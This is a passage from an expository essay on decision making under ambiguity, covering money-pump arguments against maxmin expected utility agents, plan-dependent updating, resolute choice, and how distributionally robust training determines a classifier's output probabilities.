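If the agent doesn't invest, its best plan is to bet on black, which is $f_1$ and is worth 10/3. If it invests, its best plan is to bet on red, which is $f_4 - S$ and is worth $20/3 - S$. An agent that keeps to its plans therefore invests and then bets on red if $S$ is below 10/3. If $S$ is above 10/3, it doesn't invest and bets on black.

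By the time the agent bets, the investment decision is past and it knows the ball isn't yellow. Whether or not it invested, it chooses between the same colours for the same prize, and the payoffs differ only by the constant $S$. Yet it bets on red if it has spent the money and on black if it hasn't. If it updates by dropping the troublesome distributions, it believes that red has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 after investing, but between 0 and 2/3 after not investing, even though it learned the same thing in both cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that economics teachers work hard to train students not to let sunk costs affect their decisions.

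With $S = 3$, the three ways of choosing lead to different results:

| Agent | What it does | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Invests, then bets on black | 7 | −3 | 7 | 1/3 |
| Sophisticated | Doesn't invest, bets on black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Keeps to its plan | Invests, then bets on red | −3 | 7 | 7 | 11/3 |

All three agents share one standard, the worst-case value at the start, and the agent that keeps to its plan does best by it. The naive agent does worst, although its result isn't dominated here, because it gains more on yellow than the sophisticated agent does. The sophisticated agent would not invest even a small amount, because it knows that it will bet on black, and for someone who bets on black, the worst case is that there are no yellow balls.

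Siniscalchi thinks the mention of sunk costs is mostly rhetoric. Even if $S$ is 0 and one looks at the two halves of the tree separately, the agent bets on red in one and on black in the other. The cost only determines which half the agent enters. This seems right, but the behavior is still odd, because the bet depends on what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow, and the agent knows it isn't.

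In fact, Siniscalchi dislikes this too, and offers an example that he finds more telling. An urn of 90 balls holds 30 black ones and at most 30 red ones, and the rest are yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 1. Suppose first that yellow pays nothing. The agent plans to bet on black, and Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps the whole credal set, so black's probability after "not yellow" is anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Now suppose that yellow pays 1. Betting on red becomes an optimal plan (tied with black), and to protect it the rule has to discard every distribution except the one that gives each colour 1/3. The agent then treats black and red as exactly equally likely. (If the urn may hold slightly more than 30 red balls, red is the only optimal plan, and nearly all the ambiguity still disappears.)

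So the agent is unsure of the odds in one game and sure of them in the other, although it has the same information about the urn in both. Ellsberg and most theorists since have taken ambiguity to depend on how much one knows. On Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, it also depends on payoffs that the agent can no longer receive. Siniscalchi considers this a lot to accept for the sake of consistency, though he doesn't call it irrational.

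### Facts about the models and standards of rationality

The journal *Economics and Philosophy* published the critique in 2009, with comments by Siniscalchi and the economist Sujoy Mukerji and a rejoinder. The two sides agreed on much of the mathematics. Both accept that Ellsberg's preferences and fact-based updating together lead to a reversal, and Hanany and Klibanoff say that their updating depends on the plan and the available options.

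One factual disagreement is over how many models the critique covers. Al-Najjar and Weinstein aim it at every theory that treats Ellsberg's choices as rational and gives up the sure-thing principle to allow them, except theories with incomplete preferences, such as Walley's. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many of their key arguments don't apply to quite a few of the newer models.

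Both claims can be true, depending on what a model is required to do. Hanany and Klibanoff observe that if the agents in a model reason backwards through the tree, treating each remaining part as if it were the whole problem, the model cannot produce Ellsberg's choices in the two-stage urn. Such a model avoids the reversal there because it rules out the choices that cause it.

Switching from MEU to the smooth ambiguity model, its best-known alternative, doesn't get rid of the problem. This model averages over the distributions, giving extra weight to bad expected values, instead of taking the minimum. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024) work out when it satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency for a given piece of news. It does if the agent is certain of the probability of the news, or if no ambiguity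 remains once the news has arrived. Otherwise, the agent's aversion to ambiguity must not vary with how well off it is, and its beliefs must meet a further, rather complicated condition. They describe this range of cases as narrower than one would have hoped.

The other factual disagreement is about why people choose as they do in Ellsberg's experiment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that subjects misapply the habit of being wary of bets, which is sensible outside the laboratory because someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects, of different ages and in different countries, make this mistake, and he mentions experiments that try to control for it. The dispute matters for psychology, but an agent with MEU preferences and prior-by-prior updating will reverse its choice in the urn example wherever its preferences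 came from.

The remaining disagreements are about what counts as rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that a rational agent would not pay to bind itself against its own later judgment, or take account of payoffs it can no longer receive. Siniscalchi says that this view expresses their own taste in models and that no basic principle of rationality requires it. Mukerji adds that the Ellsberg examples don't show the appeal of ambiguity aversion well, and that reasonable people facing real problems may well want to act on it.

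Siniscalchi requires, as a minimum, that preferences be transitive and not lead to strictly dominated choices. This rules out a naive chooser who has thought it over and feels no embarrassment, who would count as rational if surviving reflection were all that mattered. Like his opponents, Siniscalchi therefore holds agents to a standard whether or not they accept it, but he differs from them in how much the standard includes.

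Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) begin *Rejoinder* with their own concession that Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley exposed real weaknesses in the foundations of economics, because the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them. A Bayesian facing the urn can avoid the reversal by assigning red any probability between 0 and 2/3, but the theory doesn't determine which.

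## Whether looking ahead removes the money pump

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the sophisticated chooser in the urn example avoids dominated results. But the chooser would have paid a broker to hold it to its plan, and an MEU agent may also pay to avoid relevant information. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) build a money pump from this willingness to pay in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*.

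Looking ahead can protect an agent with cyclic preferences from a money pump. Suppose an agent owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it knows that a trader will offer it C, then B, then A again for a small charge, it takes C and stops, as Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). If it accepted B, it would go on to buy back A, and it prefers keeping C to paying the charge and ending up with A.

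The trader can get around this by first offering to end the game and let the agent keep A for a small fee. If the agent declines, the trader will offer B for A, and if it declines that too, C for A. The agent knows it would accept C at the end, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B, so the agent pays. It could have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers.

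The fee also comes first in Elga and Gustafsson's pump, but the agent's preferences don't have to be cyclic. They only have to change when the agent learns something.

### A coin and an unknown probability

Let H be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be a proposition on which the agent has little evidence, such as that there is life on other planets. In every distribution in the credal set, H has probability 0.5, U has some probability $u$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and the two are independent. Tickets on H and not-H are then worth 0.5 each, and tickets on U and not-U are worth 0.2 each.

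Before the agent sees the coin, someone tells it whether H and U have the same truth value. The answer is "same" if both are true or both are false, and "different" otherwise. Each answer has a probability of 0.5 whatever $u$ is, so

$$P(H \mid \text{same}) = \frac{0.5\,u}{0.5} = u, \qquad P(H \mid \text{different}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-u)}{0.5} = 1-u.$$

The probability of H given either answer can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent therefore values the ticket on H at 0.5 before the answer and at 0.2 after it, whichever answer it gets. Statisticians call this dilation because the range of probabilities widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

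The ticket was worth 0.5 at first because it was a hedge. A high $u$ makes heads likely after "same" and unlikely after "different", and these effects cancel. Once the answer arrives, only one of the effects remains, so the agent values the ticket at the worst $u$ for that answer, which is $u = 0.2$ after "same" and $u = 0.8$ after "different".

A naive chooser with no ticket will buy one for 0.45, since it values the ticket at 0.5. After hearing the answer, it values the ticket at only 0.2 and will sell it for 0.25. This is a sure loss of 0.20, however the coin lands and whether or not U is true. The other party needs to know nothing about the coin or U beyond the answer, which the chooser also hears.

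An agent that likes ambiguity also loses 0.20, but by trading in the opposite order. If it ranks options by their best expected value over the credal set, it values a ticket on H at 0.5 before the answer and 0.8 afterwards, so it will sell the ticket for 0.55 and then buy it back for 0.75.

### Paying to be spared the answer

A sophisticated chooser with no ticket turns down the first trade, because it can see that it would sell the ticket for 0.25 later. But suppose it already owns a ticket on H, and a stranger announces that the agent will hear the answer and then receive an offer of 0.25 for the ticket. For a fee of 0.20, the stranger will withhold both the answer and the offer. The agent could end up with any of these results:

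| What the agent does | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the fee and keeps the ticket | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Declines, hears the answer, sells | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Declines, hears the answer, keeps the ticket | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent would like the third result best, but it knows that it will sell the ticket once it has heard the answer, so it can only get one of the first two. It prefers the one in which it pays the fee, so it pays. It would have paid any fee below 0.25 to keep a ticket that it could lose only by choosing to sell.

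Paying the fee is both a dominated choice and a sure loss. It is dominated because it leaves the agent with 0.20 less in every state than declining the fee and keeping the ticket. It is a sure loss because the agent owned the ticket at the start and the only transaction it accepted was to hand over 0.20, so it is 0.20 worse off in every state than if it had never met the stranger. The agent can reply that it couldn't rely on itself to keep the ticket. The only alternative it expected to carry out was selling for 0.25, which doesn't dominate paying, because paying does better on heads.

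The earlier proof that voluntary trades can't end in a sure loss doesn't cover this case, even though the agent pays to avoid learning anything. The proof requires each trade to raise the worst-case value of what the agent holds. Paying the fee lowers that value from 0.50 to 0.30, but the agent accepts because it expects to end up with only 0.25 if it declines.

The stranger must charge less than 0.25 per ticket. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, by contrast, a longer version of the pump against cyclic preferences takes more than $1,000,000 from the agent for something it already owned. The stranger must also control whether the agent hears the answer. If the agent could avoid hearing it for free, it would do so and keep both the ticket and its money.

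Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes a case where a more persistent stranger can exploit a sophisticated agent that owns nothing. The agent gives a probability of 1/5 to the possibility that tomorrow it will think A no more than 50% likely. It now gives A a probability of 3/4 on the condition that this happens. A bookmaker sells it a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if its opinion drops in this way, and a bet on A that costs 15 and pays 20, with a refund if the drop doesn't happen. If the drop does happen, the bookmaker buys back the bet on A for 10. The agent loses 1 whether or not its opinion drops.

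An agent that foresaw this might refuse today's bets. The philosopher Brian Skyrms answered that the bookmaker can come back tomorrow anyway, offer 10 for a bet on A, and add a small bonus to every bet. Refusing today would not prevent tomorrow's bad sale, so the agent may as well accept today's bets and collect the bonuses, but it still loses overall.

This trick fails against an MEU agent with no ticket on H. After the answer, it would want at least 0.8 to sell a ticket it didn't own, because heads may have a probability of 0.8. It would accept 0.25 only if it had bought a ticket earlier, so refusing to buy one protects it. The pump works on a sophisticated MEU agent only when the agent already owns something the answer would make less attractive.

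### The general argument

Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent prefers a ticket on H to a ticket on U, and a ticket on not-H to a ticket on not-U. As with Ellsberg's pattern, no single probability distribution fits both preferences. They don't assume that the agent follows MEU, or even that it has a credal set. H needn't have a known probability, so the argument applies even if everything is somewhat ambiguous.

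The agent must rank every pair of options, and its rankings must be transitive, both before and after it learns something. There is one further condition, which Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination. Once the agent has learned something, its ranking of two options depends only on what they pay in the states that are still possible. (Al-Najjar and Weinstein called this fact-based updating.) The reversal then follows in three steps:

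1. After "same", a ticket on H and a ticket on U pay the same in every remaining state, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between tickets on not-H and not-U.
2. After "different", a ticket on not-H pays the same as a ticket on U, and a ticket on not-U pays the same as a ticket on H. An agent that still preferred not-H to not-U would therefore have to prefer U to H. It can't also prefer H to U, so it must have given up at least one of its original preferences.
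3. Take a preference that it gives up, and call the ticket it used to prefer $X$ and the other one $Y$. The agent prefers $X$ now, but it knows that it will find $Y$ at least as good after either answer.

The agent can't avoid the money pump by treating one of the answers as too unlikely to matter. If it ignored "different", it would be indifferent between H and U from the start. If it ignored "same", it would treat H like not-U and U like not-H, and its two original preferences would contradict each other.

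The last step turns this reversal into a money pump. The agent may only be indifferent between $X$ and $Y$ after hearing the answer, so Elga and Gustafsson start it with $X$ minus a tiny penalty, which ensures that it will swap for $Y$ if it hears the answer. Before hearing the answer, it prefers $X$ to $Y$ by more than the penalty, so it will pay a little extra to avoid hearing it.

In the coin example, $X$ is the ticket on H, and $Y$ can be the ticket on U. Both tickets are worth 0.2 after either answer. If the agent starts with the H ticket and a debt of 0.01, it will later swap the ticket and the debt for the U ticket, because 0.2 is more than 0.19. Before the answer, the H ticket and the debt are together worth 0.49 and the U ticket only 0.2, so the agent would pay up to 0.29 to prevent the swap. In the earlier version, $Y$ was the sure 0.25.

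Elga and Gustafsson also avoid a standard objection to backward induction, the method of working back from an agent's last choice to its first. The method usually assumes that an agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that such an agent would have evidence against its own rationality. In the new pump, paying the fee ends the game, so the agent only needs to trust itself to choose rationally if it has made no irrational choice so far. If declining the fee were rational, the agent would reach its later choice without having made a mistake, and it would swap for $Y$. It knows this, and it prefers paying the fee to ending up with $Y$, so declining isn't rational.

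### Earlier arguments

Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1988 that some ambiguity-averse agents who look ahead make a series of choices that they regard from the start as worse than something they could have guaranteed. The proof uses options that combine uncertain states with lotteries at known odds, adds conditions on how the agent ranks those lotteries, and relies on the strong form of backward induction that Binmore criticised. Seidenfeld concluded that a theory of ambiguity should let agents leave some options unranked, as Levi's does, and keep the independence axiom, which MEU weakens.

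Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) defends a version of Seidenfeld's argument. She thinks the critical question is how to model a later choice between branches of the tree that the agent considers equally good. Elga and Gustafsson don't have to answer that question, because their small penalty makes the agent's later preference strict.

Peter Hammond's argument, also from 1988, starts from a principle he called consequentialism, which requires an agent to make the same choices in a decision tree as it would when picking from a list of all the available plans. (This is stronger than the condition of the same name in Siniscalchi's trilemma, which only requires that a choice depend on what can still happen.) An MEU agent violates the principle because it would pick "keep the ticket whatever the answer" from the list but wouldn't follow that plan in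 the tree. But a defender of MEU can reject the principle, since Hammond's argument doesn't show that violating it makes the agent worse off.

Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993 that a dynamically consistent agent that satisfies a modified version of Savage's axioms must have ordinary probabilities. One of these axioms requires that the size of the prize never affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Their result shows that an ambiguity-averse agent will change its mind. Elga and Gustafsson, who don't need that axiom, show that someone can charge the agent for doing so.

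Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, had aimed another argument directly at Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Applied to that urn, a fair coin decides which of Ellsberg's two choices the agent faces:

| Coin | Ticket for a small charge | Free ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red | Black |
| Tails | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |

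An agent with Ellsberg's preferences pays the charge whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the ball is red, the paid tickets win only on heads and the free ones only on tails. If it is black, the paid tickets win only on tails and the free ones only on heads. If it is yellow, both win only on tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, the agent has a 1/2 chance of winning with either set of tickets, so it gains nothing by paying. An MEU agent would pay any charge below 1/3.

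This agent has learned how an unrelated coin landed but nothing about the urn. Its loss is milder than the one in the 2026 pump, because paying turns out well if the coin lands heads and the ball is red. The free tickets are therefore better in their overall odds but not in every state, so Gustafsson needs the extra principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if its prizes are better and just as likely. The agent in the 2026 pump is worse off in every state, so Elga and Gustafsson don't need that principle or a coin with known odds.

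### Why Walley's conditions don't prevent the loss

Walley's coherence conditions keep an agent's buying and selling prices free of Dutch books, and prior-by-prior updating keeps them safe when news arrives. The ticket on H passes both tests. Its price is 0.5 before the answer, for both buying and selling, and the prices afterwards are 0.2 for buying and 0.8 for selling. How, then, can an MEU agent with the same credal set lose 0.20 for certain? It loses because it makes a trade that isn't on Walley's list:

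| | Before the answer | After either answer |
|---|---|---|
| Walley's agent buys the ticket below | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Walley's agent sells the ticket above | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| An MEU agent that owns the ticket sells it above | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Selling the ticket for 0.25 changes the payoff by −0.75 on heads and by 0.25 on tails. If heads has a probability of 0.8, the expected change is −0.55, so Walley's agent refuses. The MEU agent instead compares the worst-case values of the two positions, which are 0.2 for keeping the ticket and 0.25 for the cash, so it sells. Both agents have the same credal set and update it the same way, and they differ only in their rule for accepting a trade.

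Walley's agent will keep its ticket after the answer, so it has no reason to pay a fee beforehand. The drawback is that the agent strongly favors whatever it happens to have. Before the answer, it would have sold the ticket for 0.51. Afterwards it refuses to sell for 0.79, and if it had no ticket, it would refuse to buy one for 0.21.

Truman Bewley built a theory around this behaviour, in which an agent gives up what it has only for something better under every distribution in the credal set. Levi's rule is more permissive. After the answer, selling for 0.25 is best if heads has probability 0.2, and keeping the ticket is best if heads has probability 0.8, so the agent may do either. Levi's rule therefore allows an agent that bought its ticket for 0.45 to take the sure loss of 0.20, but doesn't require it to.

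Elga and Gustafsson set these theories aside because their argument assumes complete preferences, meaning that the agent ranks every pair of options. They rely on Gustafsson's separate argument that incomplete preferences lead to money pumps too. The same ticket illustrates the basic idea. After the answer, an agent holds the ticket plus 0.05 in cash. The expected value of the two together lies between 0.25 and 0.85, so the agent doesn't rank them against a sure 0.5 and may swap them for it. The agent doesn't rank the sure 0.5 against the ticket alone either, so it may then swap the 0.5 for the ticket, which leaves it with the ticket but without the 0.05.

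Each swap is permitted but not required, so the pump doesn't force the agent to lose anything. Bewley's agent refuses both swaps. An agent that follows Levi's rule could add a policy of never accepting something worse than what it has already given up, which would block the second swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes, and defends in a later chapter, that only the part of the decision tree still ahead should affect whether a choice is rational. On that assumption, what the agent used to own is irrelevant, so the policy is arbitrary. Elga made much the same objection to the idea that Sally should treat bet B differently depending on what she had refused.

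In 2020, Gustafsson wrote that money-pump arguments seemed unable to show that rational preferences must be complete. The book argues that they can. The case against incomplete preferences still looks weaker than the case against MEU, because a rule that permits a mistake is less obviously defective than a rule that requires one. But MEU ranks every pair of options, so its defenders can't answer the argument by rejecting completeness. They have to reject some other assumption, or accept that the agent pays the fee and deny that this matters.

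### States that the answer has ruled out

Elga and Gustafsson support Learning Elimination with the example of a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 500. Someone comparing two lottery tickets learns that the number is either 5 or 18. What the tickets would have paid on the other 498 numbers no longer seems relevant, however ambiguous the evidence about the draw was.

They also distinguish Learning Elimination from Savage's sure-thing principle, which ambiguity theorists reject. The sure-thing principle restricts how an agent ranks options before it learns anything, while Learning Elimination applies only afterwards. Many theories that allow Ellsberg's choices are compatible with Learning Elimination. An MEU agent that updates prior by prior satisfies it because conditioning removes the excluded states from every distribution in the set.

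In plan-dependent updating, the method of Hanany and Klibanoff, how an agent updates depends on what it planned to do. Suppose the owner of the H ticket plans to keep it. If the answer is "same", the owner must discard every distribution that gave U a probability below 0.25, because otherwise it would prefer 0.25 in cash to the ticket. If the answer is "different", it must discard every distribution that gave U a probability above 0.75. It can then keep the ticket without paying anybody.

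This works, but it makes the agent's opinion of U depend on the size of the stranger's offer, which the agent intends to refuse. That seems a poor reason to change its mind about life on other planets. If the stranger had planned to offer 0.45 for the ticket instead of 0.25, the agent would have had to conclude from "same" that U is at least 45% likely, and from "different" that it is at most 55% likely.

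The assumption about small penalties is harder to dispute. It requires that an agent that prefers $X$ to $Y$ still prefer $X$ after some sufficiently small charge. This excludes an agent that uses ambiguity only to break exact ties. Elga and Gustafsson don't count such an agent as sensitive to ambiguity, because some expected utility maximiser would behave the same way. MEU agents do much more than break ties, since the owner in the coin example will pay almost 0.25.

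### Keeping to a plan

The agent could also decide at the start to keep the ticket, listen to the answer, and then refuse the 0.25 because that was the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent neither pays a fee nor sells, so it ends up with the third and best result in the table. It doesn't have to change its beliefs about U either.

Rabinowicz distinguishes two ways a plan could lead the agent to refuse the money when the time comes. Adopting the plan might change what the agent later prefers, or the agent might keep to the plan despite preferring the cash. McClennen seems to have had the second in mind, and thought the agent should keep to a plan when it is a reasonable compromise that benefits both its earlier and later selves.

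The coin example fits this description fairly well. If the agent can't trust its later self, it pays the fee, and the later self has the ticket minus 0.20. If it can, the later self has the whole ticket, which is better in every state. But the later self already has this benefit by the time the stranger offers it 0.25. It would now rather have the cash, and under MEU it has no reason to refuse.

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because it lets earlier parts of the decision tree affect what is rational now. A defender could reply that plans are meant to do this, and that people who never treat their earlier decisions as reasons are not obviously more rational than people who do.

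Rabinowicz treats resolute choice as a special case of a more general point, that exploiters succeed only against agents that make their decisions separately. An agent that chose its responses to all the offers together at the start would never choose a combination that loses in every state, because it could refuse every offer. He therefore thinks that Dutch books and money pumps support only the conditional advice that an agent who is going to make decisions one at a time should have preferences that make it safe to do so.

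An agent can easily avoid this condition when all the offers arrive together, because it can add them up. Avoiding it over time is harder, because self-control may fail and planning for every possibility takes effort. Rabinowicz concludes that arguments about choices over time have more force than arguments about simultaneous bets. Levi disagreed, at one stage accepting only the arguments about simultaneous bets and later apparently accepting neither kind.

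If Rabinowicz is right, the new pump doesn't show that MEU is irrational for an agent that can settle its whole plan in advance and carry it out. Few people can do this, but a computer program could if it faces a short, known list of offers. The defense doesn't apply to an agent that applies MEU afresh at each decision.

### What the fee buys

A defender of MEU can also accept that the agent pays but argue that the fee buys commitment. Without that commitment, the agent would sell its ticket for 0.25, which is worse than paying the fee by its present standards. Siniscalchi similarly regards turning down free information as one of the trade-offs that ambiguity brings.

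*Money-Pump Arguments* considers this reply in the case of cyclic preferences. Gustafsson agrees that paying the fee is sensible for an agent that can't control what it will do later. But he says the argument is aimed at the agent's preferences, which are the reason it can't get what it wants for free, and not at the choice to pay.

This answer is more convincing for cyclic preferences than for MEU. Hardly anyone thinks there is a good reason to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so it is natural to blame the loss on the preferences. An MEU agent has a reason to value the ticket at 0.5 before the answer and 0.2 afterwards, because the answer removes the ticket's protection against the unknown $u$. Someone who finds that reason compelling may consider an occasional fee worth paying. But the argument does refute Ellsberg's claim that ambiguity-averse behaviour does not throw away utility, which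 was part of MEU's appeal, because the owner of the ticket throws away 0.20 in every state.

Elga and Gustafsson themselves say that the inference from pump to irrationality is incomplete. Like de Finetti's argument, it needs a converse theorem, which would prove that agents with suitable preferences can't be pumped. There are also the older objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality. No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. (Galeazzi and Rich (2026), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, ask whether sensitivity to ambiguity leads to inferior decisions, but they aren't responding to this pump.)

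In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani (2025) prove part of the converse for an agent that learns in stages and accepts or refuses a bet at each stage. The agent is safe from a sure loss if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, even if it is wrong about how likely the evidence was. Their theorem covers bets that the agent accepts at its current probabilities, but not fees that it pays to avoid learning something.

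A short argument seems to rule out those fees when the tree is finite and the agent has a single distribution. The agent's expected value for any plan today is the average of the plan's expected values after each possible answer, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. The choices that look best after each answer therefore make up the plan that looks best today. The agent doesn't expect to reverse its plan, so it will never pay to avoid an answer that it could ignore. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the claim to infinite series of offers, provided the agent uses foresight.

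An agent that gives U a probability of exactly 0.2 would even welcome the stranger. If the answer is "same", the agent gives heads a probability of 0.2 and sells the ticket for 0.25. If the answer is "different", it gives heads a probability of 0.8 and keeps the ticket. The expected value is 0.525, compared with 0.5 for the ticket alone, so the agent would pay up to 0.025 to hear the answer and receive the offer.

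## What probabilities a robustly trained model puts out

De Finetti's theorem and the argument about fees both protect an agent that has a single probability distribution. A classifier trained by DRO normally outputs one for each input. Its last layer turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, just as in a classifier trained the ordinary way. If an operator posts these numbers as two-sided prices on the possible answers to one question, nobody can make a Dutch book against the operator.

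Some robustly trained systems output a set of distributions instead of a single one. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses DRO to train an ensemble of networks that together supply such a credal set for each input, so its users still have to choose a decision rule. An ordinary robust model gives users a single distribution, which leaves open which distribution that is and how close it is to the truth.

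### The least favourable distribution

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, answer the first question with a game. A forecaster announces a distribution $q$ over the possible answers, and an opponent picks the true distribution $P$ from a credal set $C$. Under log loss (the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise), the forecaster's expected loss is

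$$S(P, q) = -\sum_y P(y) \log q(y).$$

A forecaster that knew $P$ would do best to announce $P$ itself. Its expected loss would then be the entropy $H(P)$, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The least favourable distribution $P^*$ is the member of $C$ with the highest entropy, so even a forecaster that knew it would do badly. Grünwald and Dawid's result is that announcing $P^*$ also gives the lowest worst-case loss:

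$$\min_q \max_{P \in C} S(P, q) \;=\; \max_{P \in C} \min_q S(P, q) \;=\; H(P^*).$$

The worst-case expected loss is at least $H(P^*)$, because the opponent can pick $P^*$ whatever the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces $P^*$, the worst-case expected loss is exactly $H(P^*)$. To prove this, consider moving a little way from $P^*$ towards some other member $P$ of $C$. The mixture still belongs to $C$, because $C$ is convex, so its entropy can't be higher than $H(P^*)$. The entropy starts to change along this path at the rate $S(P, P^*) - H(P^*)$, so this difference can't be positive. The forecaster's expected loss under $P$, which is $S(P, P^*)$, is therefore at most $H(P^*)$.

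The simplest version of the result assumes that $C$ is closed and convex, that there are finitely many answers, and that the loss is bounded. Log loss is unbounded, since it is infinite when the forecaster gives the true answer a probability of 0. Grünwald and Dawid cover log loss with separate theorems, one of which requires the entropy to be smooth at $P^*$, as the argument above does. The forecaster must also be free to announce any distribution, even though it ends up announcing a member of $C$. A real network meets these conditions only roughly, because it can't represent every function from inputs to distributions and its training may not find the best parameters.

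Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should forecast this way. They warn that choosing the highest-entropy distribution can conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the conflict remains under losses other than log loss.

### Pessimism about the score

Suppose two hospitals take scans that all look alike. In one hospital, 10% of the patients have a disease D, and in the other 30% do. The engineers use group DRO, which *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) defines as minimising the highest expected loss over all mixtures of several groups' data. The groups here are the hospitals, and the model isn't told which one a scan comes from. The probability of D can then be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and the expected log loss depends on the model's output as follows:

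| Output for D | Loss if the rate is 10% | Loss if the rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.765 |
| 0.2 | 0.362 | 0.639 |
| 0.3 | 0.441 | 0.611 |
| 0.4 | 0.551 | 0.632 |

The lowest worst-case loss is 0.611, so the model outputs 0.3. If the rates had been 60% and 90%, it would have output 0.6. In each case, it outputs the probability nearest to 1/2, where the answer is hardest to predict. If the set of rates contained 1/2, the model would output 1/2 and have a loss of 0.693 whatever the true rate was.

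The model outputs the worst-case probability for its own score, which may not be the worst case for the patient. An MEU agent betting that the patient is healthy would value its bet as if D had a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The robust model also outputs 0.3 in the first case, but in the second it outputs 0.6, the most optimistic probability in the set. A doctor who took "robust" to mean "errs on the side of caution" would badly misread that second output.

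The choice also depends on the loss. With two possible answers, log loss, the Brier score and zero-one loss (which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one) all have their highest entropy at 1/2, so they lead to the same member of an interval. With three answers they can differ. Grünwald and Dawid consider a quantity that can be −1, 0 or 1 and has a known average. If the average is 0.5, the least favourable distributions are:

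| Loss | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Brier score | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zero-one loss needs extra care because the forecaster announces a guess instead of a distribution. Against the least favourable distribution, guessing 0 is as good as guessing 1. But a forecaster that tosses a coin to choose between them can be wrong up to 62.5% of the time, while one that always guesses 1 is wrong at most half the time.

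Even with only two possible answers, the choice of loss can change the robust output. Grünwald and Dawid show how to build a scoring rule with almost any concave entropy. If the entropy peaked at 0.2, the robust output for the two hospitals would be 0.2. The output therefore depends on the loss the engineers chose as well as on what they thought possible.

### Sets that leave the true probabilities optimal

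A loss is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) notes that, in ordinary training, the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected loss over the whole population, although a model trained on a finite set can output different probabilities.

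Robust training preserves this property if the distributions in $U$ all have the same probability of each answer given the input and differ only in how common each input is. The true conditional probabilities then have the lowest expected loss on every input, so they have the lowest expected loss under every distribution in $U$, and therefore the lowest worst-case expected loss. This assumes that the model class contains them. If it doesn't, the model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights affect where.

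Other outputs may do as well as the true probabilities by the worst-case standard, though. Suppose a model can see whether an input belongs to group A, where the answer is "yes" 50% of the time, or to group B, where it is "yes" 10% of the time. The log loss on A can't be lower than 0.693. On B, any output from about 0.001 to 0.5 keeps the loss at or below that level, so the worst-case loss is the same for all of them. In practice, group DRO usually keeps some weight on every group, which pulls the output for B towards 0.1. But *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that on small datasets the weights can collapse onto a single hard group if they adjust too fast. To prevent this, it adds a penalty that keeps them closer to equal.

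The hospital example isn't a pure input shift, because the same scan has a different probability of D in each hospital. It would be one if the model could see which hospital took the scan. The true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 would then be optimal, though again not the only optimal outputs.

Adversarial training, which Kuhn and colleagues relate to DRO, can also change the probability of a label given the input, so it isn't a pure input shift. It alters the training inputs to mislead the model but keeps the original labels. If an altered picture of a cat lands where pictures of dogs usually are, the probability of "cat" in that region changes.

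### Reweighting the labels

Engineers often define the groups partly by the correct answer. The CT study groups its scans by both gender and diagnosis, so the five training scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma form their own group. Giving that group more weight makes that diagnosis more common in the data the model effectively learns from.

To see how much this matters, take a disease that 10% of patients have, and a test that comes back positive for 2/3 of the sick and 1/3 of the healthy. A positive result is twice as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio:

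$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 2 = \frac{2}{9}, \quad \text{so the probability is} \quad \frac{2}{11} \approx 0.18.$$

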